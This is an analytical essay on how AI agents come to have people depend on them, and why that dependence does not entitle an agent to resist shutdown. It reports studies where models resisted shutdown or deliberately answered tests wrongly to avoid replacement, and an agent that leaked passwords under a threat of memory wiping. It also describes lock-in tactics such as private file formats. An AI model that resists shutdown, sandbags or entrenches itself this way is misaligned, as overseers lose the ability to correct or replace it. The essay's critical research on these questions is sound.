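In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown need further assumptions, at least when researchers use them to predict an existential catastrophe. One such reason is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respecting people's wishes, so it matters what the goals are and how much weight each has.

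Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence weaker than it looks. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. None of these tasks involved serious harm. The criticism is reasonable, although a safety property is fragile if it depends on careful wording.

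Thorstad objects to Thornley's theorem by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares about the consequences should take it seriously. Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of goals that fits its training. Thorstad thinks this assumption doesn't account for how well current models apply what they have learned to new situations.

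If Thorstad is right, there is less reason to expect agents to gather dependants as a means of survival, because that prediction also assumes that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Dependence could still arise through carelessness even if that assumption is false.

Thorstad also warns about the "safety tax", the performance an agent loses because of a safety measure. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple grid game, such an agent chooses at random between a run of two steps and a run of five, even when the longer run would let it collect far more coins. Similarly, an agent that turns away every customer who might miss it won't do much business. How much lost business is acceptable depends on how much dependence the agent would otherwise build up, and offering a good export tool loses much less business than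 turning customers away.

Thorstad's reply to Thornley depends on somebody asking the agent to shut down. The agent learns from the request that people think something is wrong, and a well-disposed agent changes course. In the bookkeeping example, the owner thinks something is badly wrong but never makes the request because of the loss of 50.

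## How dependence grows, with and without intent

An owner can become unwilling to stop an agent despite knowing that something is badly wrong, even if nobody planned it. Dependence can grow through drift, selection or strategy. Drift occurs when an agent gains dependants because its job is to find customers. Selection occurs when people switch off the agents that nobody would miss and leave the others running. Strategy occurs when an agent collects dependants in order to keep running. Drift produces ordinary or careless dependence, strategy produces deliberate dependence, and selection can preserve any of these kinds. There is direct evidence of drift in AI agents, but the best evidence of strategy comes from company managers and banks.

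### Growth as part of the job

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to sign up small shops and handle their invoices, without limiting the number of shops. Every new shop pays a fee, so turning one away looks like doing the job badly. The bookkeeper can decide that 40 shops are enough, but if the bookkeeper disappears, the agent keeps signing up more.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, earns and spends its own money, can move between hosts so that no single company can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. The invoice agent needs only the first two abilities for people to come to depend on it. If it earns enough to cover its costs but still runs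 on one company's server, that company can shut it down at any time.

An agent can pay its own way once its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over some period, such as a month. The costs are, in order, running the language model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and effort wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite roughly one dollar an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, a low-cost model, which comes to $720 for a 30-day month. If this covers all of the invoice agent's costs and each shop pays $25 a month, the agent breaks even at 29 shops. At that point it no longer needs the bookkeeper's money, and an abrupt stop would already cost the shops $87,000.

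An agent can also earn enough to cover its own costs without anyone relying on it. Qu and colleagues mention one that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and others that trade shares or cryptocurrency. If those agents stopped, hardly anyone else would lose anything. Dependence grows when the income comes from people who build the agent's work into their own, as the shops do.

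If the invoice agent grows by 15% a month, it doubles about every five months and serves 40 × 1.15¹² ≈ 214 shops after a year. The table assumes that each shop still loses $3,000 in an abrupt stop and that one shop in ten still can't move with 30 days' notice.

| Month | Shops | Cost of an abrupt stop | Cost of an orderly stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | $120,000 | $19,200 |
| 6 | 93 | $279,000 | $44,600 |
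| 12 | 214 | $642,000 | $102,700 |
| 24 | 1,145 | $3,435,000 | $549,600 |

The 15% monthly growth rate is an assumption, and few businesses keep up that pace for two years. At 5% a month, the agent would have 72 shops after a year, and an abrupt stop would cost $216,000. In both cases, the agent does the same things in the twelfth month as in the first. At the faster rate, however, $200,000 of expected harm would justify an abrupt stop at the start but not six months later.

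The table also holds each shop's loss fixed, which is probably optimistic, because shops gradually forget how to do their own books. If the loss per shop rose by 2% a month, it would reach about $3,800 after a year, and an abrupt stop would cost about $814,000. Even if the agent took on no new customers, the cost of stopping it abruptly would rise from $120,000 to $152,000 for the original 40 shops.

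Qu and colleagues also expect agents to become employers. A platform called RentAHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks, and Qu and colleagues warn that agents could use human labour to help themselves persist and grow. Employees who would lose their wages if an agent stopped also depend on it. If the invoice agent hired two people at $2,000 a month to telephone late payers, and each would need two months to find other work, an abrupt stop would cost them $4,000 each. That adds little to a total of $642,000, but each employee would lose more than any shop, and a story about two people losing their jobs would probably get more attention than one about 214 sets of books.

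The agent's conduct may get worse during the same months. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that illicit work pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Stopping the agent would then protect its victims but harm the honest customers who depend on it.

Qu and colleagues report that agents can cover their costs on a range of benchmark tasks, but it is less certain whether agents can earn steadily outside a test. Most benchmarks consist of isolated tasks, while a business has to operate continuously, across many services, as prices and rules change.

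### Agents that run shops and cafés

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that works on AI safety, has put agents in charge of real businesses. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details. Human baristas make the coffee and get their instructions from Mona through Slack, a workplace messaging service. With a budget of $21,000, Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries.

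This is an example of drift in a real business. Mona could acquire staff and suppliers without any interest in its own survival, because a café can't run without them.

Customers have been harder to attract. About four weeks after the opening, PBS's *The barista is human* reported sales of a little over $5,700, or roughly $200 a day. By then Mona had spent more than $16,000 of the budget, including one-off costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, which left no revenue to pay the baristas, so the café did not break even.

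Some people who deal with Mona would be better off without it. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes a diagram that the police sent back for revision, and repeated emails to suppliers under the heading "EMERGENCY" after Mona's own ordering mistakes. Willison considers it unethical to run trials that take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. These burdens would end if Mona were stopped, so they should be weighed against the stop cost.

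Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened the same month under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna had $100,000 to spend and, according to the podcast page *World's first AI store manager*, signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. In August it decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Schäfer's German report from September, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, describes a shop that was losing money but had contented staff.

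In another trial, the start-up HurumoAI, every co-founder and employee except the journalist Evan Ratliff is an AI agent, Ratliff told Scientific American. The only other people who could depend on the company staying open are its users and suppliers.

In the café and the shop, commitments came much sooner than profits. An agent can sign a lease and hire people in its first weeks, long before anyone knows whether it will cover its costs. Without supervision, such an agent would probably stop when the money ran out, which would also be abrupt and might leave wages unpaid.

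The trials are weaker evidence that agents become hard to stop, because Andon Labs is present, pays the bills and could hand either business to a human manager. The baristas could then keep their jobs, so they depend on the café much more than on Mona. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for Andon Labs. If marketing is its only purpose, the shop's survival is little evidence that its customers need it.

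### Which agents people leave running

Even if no agent tried to become indispensable, the ones still running after a few years would tend to be hard to stop. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents have customers who would suffer from a shutdown. Each month, owners and hosts switch off 10% of the agents that nobody needs and 1% of the agents with dependants. After two years, 72 of the 900 unneeded agents remain, along with 79 of the 100 with dependants. Agents with dependants have gone from a tenth of the total to just over half. After three years they make up 77%, although no agent has changed its behaviour or signed up a new customer.

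The percentages are invented, but the effect requires only that agents differ in how many people rely on them and that reliance makes a shutdown less likely.

An unsupervised agent also has to pay its bills. Agents that manage this for years will often have subscribers, and people keep paying for a service they would miss. So the same selection for agents that people depend on can happen even if nobody considers a shutdown. Mona escapes it because Andon Labs covers the losses, whereas an agent with ten customers a day and no sponsor would have disappeared by now.

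Agents that nobody needs are more likely to be stopped, so it is risky to guess agents' motives from the ones that survive. A survey of agents still running after three years would leave out those that nobody needed. It would find that most agents had people depending on them, and readers might conclude that agents make themselves indispensable. A better study would start from a register of new agents and record how many people relied on each one and when it stopped.

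A developer who copies the design of an agent that has lasted three years may also copy whatever made it hard to leave, such as a private file format, without knowing that the format helped the agent last.

GPT-4o shows that users can get a shutdown reversed. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model. OpenAI brought it back within days for paying customers, even though it had the authority to withdraw its own product and had a successor ready. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests delayed the model's retirement by about six months. This suggests that people who depend on a system may be able to delay a stop but not prevent it.

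Attachment can also make a change of model feel like a loss. In 2023, an update to the companion chatbot Replika added safeguards against erotic role play and replaced the underlying language model. The service kept running, but *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes reports that many users were devastated. Someone who has talked to one character for months or years may not accept a safer model with the same name as a substitute.

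Companion chatbots can encourage users to become attached to them. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user, called the relationship unique and irreplaceable, and kept pushing for more engagement. They also said they felt obliged to look after their companions. If a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that users return to most often, it could easily end up with the version that says "I need you", whether or not any version intended to keep users from leaving.

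### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Economists have modeled how people make themselves indispensable on purpose. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) gives the example of a secretary who uses the employer's resources to become irreplaceable, by keeping records in a way that nobody else can easily work out. Similarly, a plant manager might always be halfway through a project that no one else could finish.

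Their formal model concerns a chief executive who invests shareholders' money. Let I be the amount invested in a line of business that this manager runs better than any available replacement. Before the manager's pay, the firm is worth:

V = a·B(I) − p·I

Here a is the manager's ability, B(I) is the profit for each unit of ability, and p is the price of a unit of investment. Profit rises with investment, but more and more slowly. A replacement has a lower ability, b. The investment is irreversible, so the board can't recover the money by dismissing the manager. A dismissal would therefore cost the firm:

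(a − b)·B(I)

Each extra dollar of investment widens this gap. A wider gap raises the manager's pay, because a board that would lose more by dismissing the manager will concede more in negotiations.

In an illustration with a = 10, b = 8, p = 1 and B(I) = 2√I, the manager's pay is half the cost of a dismissal, and the manager owns a fifth of the firm.

| | Investment that is best for the firm | Investment that is best for the manager |
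|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 100 | 196 |
| Value of the firm before the manager's pay | 100 | 84 |
| Cost of replacing the manager | 40 | 56 |
| Manager's pay | 20 | 28 |
| Left for all shareholders | 80 | 56 |
| Manager's pay plus a fifth of what is left | 36 | 39.2 |

The manager invests almost twice as much as the firm should. This destroys 16 units of value so that the manager can gain 3.2, and Shleifer and Vishny warn that managers can waste a lot in pursuit of fairly small gains. In the basic model, only the manager's own shares limit the overspending, so a manager with a smaller stake would invest even more. An AI agent usually has no stake in its principal's wealth.

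The model applies whether a manager wants money, fame or the freedom to pursue a favourite project, because being hard to replace helps with all of them. Similarly, the usual argument for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown is that staying in operation helps with most goals they might have.

An investment entrenches a manager only if a successor can't easily undo it. Shleifer and Vishny say that hiring workers does little to entrench a manager, because a new one can dismiss them. By that standard, Luna's payroll gives it almost no protection from a human successor, though it gives more protection from closure of the shop, since the staff would then lose their jobs. A private record format protects an agent in both cases, because a successor can't read the records and the shops can't take them elsewhere.

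Managers can also entrench themselves through informal promises. If employees trust the chief executive to reward them later, and wouldn't trust a successor, the firm loses their loyalty along with the executive. Shleifer and Vishny's example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, Steve Ross, left. Similarly, a shop may have spent two years teaching the invoice agent which late payers to treat gently, and an ordinary data export doesn't include that knowledge. But somebody could copy the agent's memory file to a replacement, whereas Ross couldn't pass on his friendship with Spielberg to a successor. So an agent should be easier to replace than a comparable manager, provided someone has access to its memory and the replacement can use it.

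The model also predicts that when better replacements appear, an incumbent will move the firm into work where the incumbent still has an advantage. New AI models arrive every few months, so an agent's general ability quickly stops being special. An agent that wanted to stay would therefore have reason to steer its customers towards custom reports and links that only it understood, though an agent might also build these just to please its customers.

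Shleifer and Vishny face this problem with managers too. They accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, even though such investments entrench the manager. They also admit it would be extremely difficult to disprove the rival theory that managers simply like these projects.

One important difference from the problem of stop costs is who bears the cost. In the model, the shareholders, who are the principal, bear the cost of replacing the manager, whereas the shops bear the cost of stopping the invoice agent.

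### What banks paid to become too big to fail

Banks are a closer match in this respect, because the harm from a bank's collapse falls largely on outsiders. Creditors who expect the government to rescue a bank that is too big to fail lend to it at lower rates. A bank therefore benefits financially when its failure would be dangerous to others, and *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) estimates the size of that benefit.

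Brewer and Jagtiani studied 406 American bank mergers announced between 1991 and 2004. Regulators never published a list of banks they would rescue, so the researchers used the commonly assumed threshold of $100 billion in assets. For each merger, they measured how far the offer exceeded the target's market price five days before the announcement. They then compared mergers that took the combined bank over the threshold with mergers that didn't, controlling for size, risk and other features of the deal.

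In the eight mergers that crossed the threshold, the buyers paid at least $15.3 billion extra in total, or about $1.9 billion a merger, and the paper's estimates go up to $23 billion. Investors also seem to have believed that crossing the threshold was beneficial. The combined share value of buyer and target rose around the announcements, after controlling for other factors, and the merged banks could issue bonds at lower rates than before.

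Eight mergers is a small number, and when Brewer and Jagtiani measure the premium as a percentage of the target's price, it is significant only at the 10% level. The buyers may also have paid some of the premium for market power or political influence, which come with size whether or not anyone expects a rescue. But the estimate counts only what the buyers paid the targets' shareholders. The buyers presumably expected to keep some of the benefit, so crossing the threshold was probably worth more than the estimate.

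These banks paid for advantages such as cheap borrowing, which they got because of the damage their collapse would do. They didn't have to want that damage. An AI agent's owners could respond to a similar incentive. If regulators are lenient with services that many people need, or investors value them more highly, a company has a reason to make its agent indispensable, even if the agent is indifferent to its own future. Qu and colleagues identify a related incentive to make an agent independent of any single platform. Such an agent is less exposed to suspended accounts and policy changes, so its developer can expect more reliable returns.

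### An agent that sold mugs to avoid deletion

The best-known story of an AI agent seeking customers to avoid being switched off comes from the British mathematician Hannah Fry. Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent called Cass with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. They gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. Cass designed a mug with a programmer joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how. The team then told Cass they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m.

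Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor and told them about its deadline and what would happen if it failed. It also pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and sent many other messages and posts. It sold nothing, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). That article appeared in November, but the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) had already recommended the video of the experiment in May.

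The experimenters had told Cass that a sale would save it, so Cass didn't have to discover that customers can protect an agent. They had also asked it to sell mugs, and an agent that was only trying hard to complete that task might have sent the same emails. There was no second copy of Cass, with the same deadline but without the threat of deletion, for comparison. A sale also wouldn't have created a dependant, because someone who has bought a mug loses nothing when the shop closes.

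Cass's appeal to the editor is more relevant, because Cass offered its own deletion as a reason for a stranger to pay attention. In another test, Fry posed as an engineer and told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything. Cass handed over passwords and access keys, although the team had told it not to share anything sensitive with this person. Cass may have complied because of the threat, or it may just have been easy to fool.

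### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether agents choose the option that would make them harder to replace. Experiments on shutdown resistance show that some models will interfere with a shutdown, but these experiments start after somebody has decided to shut the model down. The choices that create dependence come earlier, when people may not be thinking about shutdown.

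The closest study is *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave tool-using agents decisions about themselves in 142 scenarios. For example, a simulated person might ask the agent to accept deletion, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. Across 15 models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26% of episodes. The rate was highest, at 69%, when the agent had to give up access or computing power, which suggests that agents may be slow to release resources they already hold. But none of the study's nine types of decision involves taking on a customer, signing a contract or choosing how easily a successor could take over.

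One comparison shows that an agent behaves differently when people depend on it. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. The increase could reflect concern for the clinic rather than self-preservation. In another pair of scenarios, agents opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). Yet agents also deliberately answered a knowledge test wrongly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Both motives seem possible, and an agent that resists for the clinic's sake is no easier to remove than one that resists to preserve itself.

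*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives some reason to expect dependence to grow through drift more often than through strategy. In its tests, agents rarely broke rules to gain an advantage. Making a forbidden shortcut more useful for the task had more effect than telling the agent that its existence was at stake, and the study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that agents blocked the outcome twice as often when they faced deletion (24% of episodes) as when they faced only restrictions (12%). The studies measured different behaviour in different settings, so neither settles how an agent would choose its customers or file formats.

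Researchers could test this directly with the invoice agent. They would ask it to set up records for 40 shops and offer it two formats that are equally fast, cheap and reliable. Any bookkeeping program can read one of them, while only this agent can easily read the other. The researchers would change a single line in the owner's notes between runs. In some runs, the owner plans to decide next month whether to replace the agent. In others, the owner plans to decide whether to replace an unrelated tool, such as the payment processor. The researchers would measure how often the agent picks the format that only it can easily read.

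If an agent chooses a format that a successor can't read in 20% of runs, whether or not its replacement is under discussion, the lock-in is careless. If the rate rises when its replacement is under discussion, carelessness can't explain the difference. An innocent explanation would be hard to find, because a coming handover is a good reason to choose a format that the successor can read. About 300 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 30%.

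The experimenters could then make the private format cost each shop an extra $5, $10 or $20 a month, and see how much of the shops' money an agent would spend to stay hard to replace. This extra spending would correspond to the premium the banks paid. They could also test contracts by letting the agent choose between monthly terms and a two-year commitment. A model might recognise the test and behave unusually well. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. But choosing a file format is subtler than refusing to shut down, and a model that suspected a test could avoid the suspicious choice without giving anything up.

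## The argument that continuing is a duty

Once people depend on an agent, anyone who wants to keep it running can make a moral case for doing so, whether the dependence grew by accident or by design. The argument has four premises:

1. If the agent stops, people who rely on it will suffer harm.
2. Whoever leads others to rely on them must not leave those people worse off.
3. Only the agent's continued operation meets that duty.
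4. The duty outranks stopping on request, and it still holds when nobody with authority is present.

The conclusion is that the agent ought to continue. The argument doesn't depend on the agent valuing its own survival or having interests of its own. An agent with no preference about being switched off could accept every step, and so could a kind owner. The premises resemble what most people believe about good doctors, who don't leave halfway through an operation when their shift ends.

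### Which kind of stop does the harm?

Premise 1 is true of the invoice agent and its 40 shops, but it does not distinguish an abrupt stop from an orderly one. The losses from an abrupt stop are a reason to give notice, and the agent can send that notice itself today. An agent that has run unsupervised for a year and only now warns that stopping would be a disaster could have given a month's notice at any time during that year.

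An orderly stop would still cost the shops $19,200, so a weaker version of premise 1 holds. But the premise covers only the people who lose when the agent stops, not anyone the agent harms by continuing.

### What people owe to those who rely on them

Premise 2 has good support in moral philosophy. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen, 2011) explains that the philosopher Thomas Scanlon counts breaking a promise among a wider class of wrongs, which concern what we owe to people we have led to expect something of us.

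Scanlon thinks these duties can exist without a shared custom of promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example in which two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's lost hunting weapon at his feet. They share no social institutions, but they can still bind themselves to return the weapons. If that is right, an agent's customers don't lose their claim merely because software has never taken part in the human practice of promising.

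*Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) quotes in full a principle of Scanlon's against deliberate deception. The principle forbids getting people to do something by leading them to expect a return that you don't intend to provide, when you can foresee that they will lose heavily. An agent would break it by persuading shops to hand over their records on the understanding that they could leave at any time, while planning to withhold the export of those records.

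Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) argues that special responsibilities come from vulnerability rather than promises, so that we owe particular care to people whose interests depend heavily on what we do. Adams's *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (2014) similarly traces much of our responsibility for outcomes to the fact that people count on each other, and argues that someone can become responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault.

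American tort law has a comparable rule. A person who undertakes to protect somebody else, even without pay, must take reasonable care and may be liable if the other person is harmed by relying on that help. Courts apply the rule more readily to physical injury than to purely financial loss, so it fits a patient who depends on an AI agent better than a shopkeeper who does.

These views justify premise 2 even where the dependence is careless or ordinary. How much the agent owes is less clear, because it depends on the baseline for "worse off". The tort rule normally lets a helper withdraw if the other person ends up no worse off than before the help began. By that standard, an orderly stop leaves only the four stranded shops worse off, by $600 each, so the agent owes $2,400. This figure counts each shop's past savings, which a court might not do. If the baseline is the shops' position today,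 the agent owes $19,200.

### Looking after customers without running for ever

Premise 3 turns a duty to look after people into a duty to keep running. Scanlon's writing on expectations gives little support for that step. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that Scanlon proposes four principles, and only the one about promises requires people to do what they led others to expect. The others allow a warning or compensation instead. The invoice agent could warn the shops, help another service take over their accounts, or pay for their losses, and still stop.

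The principle about promises, Principle F, is stricter. It applies when a promiser intentionally leads another person to expect them to do something, knows that the person wants assurance, and aims to provide it, and when both of them know all this. The promiser must then do it unless the other person releases them or there is a special justification for not doing it.

So it matters what the agent promised. A shop that pays by the month has been promised a month's invoicing. An agent that told its customers it would always be there has promised far more, and it should have known better, because such a promise is easy to avoid. Thomsen notes that speakers can qualify the expectation they create, for instance by adding "I may change my mind". An agent can do this with a line in its terms of service that lets either side leave with 30 days' notice.

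Courts rarely force anyone to keep providing a service, either, so an order to serve 40 shops indefinitely would be very unusual. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lon Fuller and William Perdue influentially argued in 1939 that the damages courts award make most sense as a measure of the harm people suffered by relying on the promise. Its *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quote a further principle of Scanlon's, which permits remedies beyond that loss as long as they aren't excessive.

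Compensation works only if somebody can pay it. At $25 a shop, the invoice agent takes in $1,000 a month and keeps $280 after running costs of $720. It would need 69 months to save the $19,200 an orderly stop costs, but only nine months to save the $2,400 it owes on the more lenient baseline. An agent that has spent its surplus on finding new customers can't fairly cite lack of money as a reason to continue.

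Continuing increases the agent's obligation to the shops rather than fulfilling it. As the shops forget how to do their own books, each stands to lose more if the agent stops. A year from now, the case for running another year would therefore look stronger than it does today.

Premise 3 can still be true for a while. If a patient's treatment depends on a delivery tomorrow, giving notice is useless, and compensation won't help if the patient dies. The agent then has to arrange the delivery. That duty lasts until somebody else can take over, and it includes looking for a replacement. Basing the duty on the patient's vulnerability leads to the same limit, because a patient who can get identical deliveries elsewhere depends less on this agent.

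### What a promise to a customer cannot change

Premise 4 is that the duty to customers outranks an instruction to stop. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which an agent acts for a principal and is "subject to the principal's control". If premise 4 is true without limits, an agent that gains enough customers is no longer subject to that control.

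Instructions also have implied limits. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, and asks whether the agent may use any platform that makes money or whether the instruction carries unstated restrictions. Most people would say the restrictions exist. Likewise, a bookkeeper who tells an agent to sign up shops hasn't authorised it to build a business that nobody can close.

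Under agency law, a company can be bound by a promise its agent wasn't allowed to make. Suppose a sales manager promises a client five years of personal attention, although the company lets its managers offer only one. If the company gave the client reason to believe that the manager could make such an offer, it may have to honour the contract or pay damages. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it has to come from something the company said or did, not from the agent's own claims. But the promise doesn't change the terms between the manager and the company. The company can still dismiss the manager the next morning for exceeding its instructions, even if the client has a claim against it.

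The invoice agent's promises may likewise bind the bookkeeper to the shops, but they can't expand the authority the bookkeeper gave the agent. Otherwise an agent could avoid following any instruction by first promising a customer that it would disobey.

When nobody with authority is present, the agent has no order to disobey, and its last instructions may well cover work for existing customers. But absence doesn't give it new powers. A principal's death generally ends an agent's authority, at least once the agent learns of it. The law makes exceptions for emergencies. Traditionally, a ship's master who couldn't reach the owner could sell cargo that was about to rot. That power lasts only as long as the emergency and exists to protect what is already on board, so it would be a poor basis for signing up new customers every week.

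Some duties to third parties outrank instructions. If a hospital manager orders a surgeon to leave in the middle of an operation, the surgeon should refuse. But the refusal is justified only until the surgeon finishes or a colleague takes over, and other doctors, and perhaps a court, can later judge whether it was right. An unsupervised agent would decide for itself how much harm stopping would do and when the danger had passed.

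### The kidnapper's argument

The four premises treat the customers' dependence as a fact that the agent only reports, but the agent may have caused it. *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (Cohen, 1991) uses a kidnapper's argument to show why that matters. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents and that he won't return this child unless the parents pay, so the parents should pay.

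Cohen grants that the premises are true and that paying kidnappers is often justified. A friend of the family could make the argument to the parents without embarrassment, but the kidnapper can't, because the kidnapper chose to make the child's return depend on payment. Someone who makes a premise true can be asked to justify doing so, and the kidnapper has no justification.

Cohen was arguing against the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of such cuts argued that talented people would produce more and that the poor would benefit. Cohen imagines a rich person making this argument to a poor one, who can then ask why the rich person would work less hard if the rate were still 60%. This is an example of Cohen's interpersonal test, under which an argument for a policy must be able to justify it when any member of society makes the argument to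 any other. An argument fails if the speaker can't justify the conduct it assumes.

Suppose the invoice agent tells a shop that it has to keep running because the shop can't move its records. How much the agent is to blame depends on why the shop can't move them. If the agent removed a working export feature to make leaving harder, it has no good defence. If it neglected to write one, it has a weak excuse but did less wrong. If no other service will accept the shop, the agent is not at fault.

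*Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) defends incentives against Cohen by distinguishing a demand from an offer. People may receive unequal pay because they insist on it, but unequal pay can also be part of an offer that fits the ideal of a society that cooperates for mutual advantage. The distinction also applies to agents. If an agent has kept its customers free to leave, its proposal to go on serving them for $25 a month is an offer, because they can turn it down and face only the ordinary burden of moving. If the agent has taken away their means of leaving, the same proposal is much closer to a demand.

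Cohen's point is limited, because the kidnapper's disgraceful behaviour does not make the argument unsound. Cohen also observes that a kidnapper who states the terms may help the parents, since they need to know how to get their child back. An agent should likewise tell people what harm stopping it would cause, even if that harm would be its own fault. But it has no standing to use that harm as an argument for staying in charge.

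### Starting the fire that justifies the firebreak

A similar problem arises in criminal law, where people who break the law to prevent something worse can often plead necessity, which American codes call a choice of evils. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, asks what should happen when they created the emergency themselves. In the main example, a defective muffler on a camper van starts a forest fire, and the driver burns a field as a firebreak.

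When Robinson wrote, several states denied the defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency at all, even blamelessly. Under section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, people who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation lose the defence only if recklessness or negligence is enough to convict them of the offence charged. The careless driver might therefore be convicted of negligent burning, but not of intentional arson.

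Robinson finds a gap in this rule. It mentions only recklessness and negligence, so it seems to leave the defence available to someone who deliberately starts a forest fire to have an excuse for burning an enemy's farm. That person would be better protected than the driver with the bad muffler, despite being more at fault.

Robinson would let everyone keep the defence for burning the firebreak, but would punish anyone who caused the emergency for that earlier act, according to what they intended or risked at the time. Taking the defence away could discourage the arsonist from saving the town. It would also let the field's owner lawfully obstruct the rescue, and two people could burn the same field side by side, one legally and the other illegally.

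Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees that we should judge people's blame separately each time they act, and thinks this leaves no theoretical puzzle. Alexander is less critical of the Model Penal Code and thinks it comes close to the right answer. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, says that most theorists would grant the defence but punish the person for contriving the conditions for it, while the criminal law mostly bars the defence.

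On Robinson's approach, an agent that trapped 40 shops may still be right to serve them for another month, but this does little to justify running indefinitely. Necessity justifies burning only the strip of field needed for a firebreak. Robinson also wants "any and all persons" to set the firebreak, because what matters is saving the town. If serving the shops is justified, it is justified for any competent bookkeeping service, so the agent has no special right to do it itself.

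The harder problem is how to punish an agent for creating the dependence. Robinson can let the arsonist keep the defence because a court can still convict the arsonist of starting the fire. A court can't send an unsupervised agent to prison, and a fine may take money that the agent would otherwise have spent on its customers. Without any penalty for the earlier act, Robinson's approach would favour an agent that deliberately made people depend on it to avoid being stopped. So if people let an agent continue for its dependants' sake, they need some other way to make sure it doesn't gain from having created the dependence.

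### The dependants did nothing wrong

The best reply to all of this is that the shops didn't remove the export, and most of them never knew it was gone. A shop that stands to lose $3,000 will lose it whether the agent was greedy, careless or kind, and it is hard to see why a shopkeeper should suffer to keep an agent from benefiting from its own misconduct.

Cohen and Robinson can both accept this. Cohen thinks that parents are often right to pay the kidnapper, and Robinson would let the arsonist burn the field. But the claim this reply establishes belongs to the shops, and they can make it on anyone able to help. They need somebody to send their invoices. If another service can do this, handing over the accounts meets their claim in full. If only the agent can do it, the agent may have to keep working for a while, but the shops, or somebody acting for them, should decide how long and on what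 terms.

Future customers matter too. Cohen mentions that paying a ransom may encourage more kidnapping, and the same worry applies here. If owners learn that an agent can avoid shutdown indefinitely because stopping it would strand 40 customers, more of them will build agents that customers depend on in this way. Moving the shops to another service protects the current customers without giving owners that incentive.

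### An agent that schedules dialysis supplies

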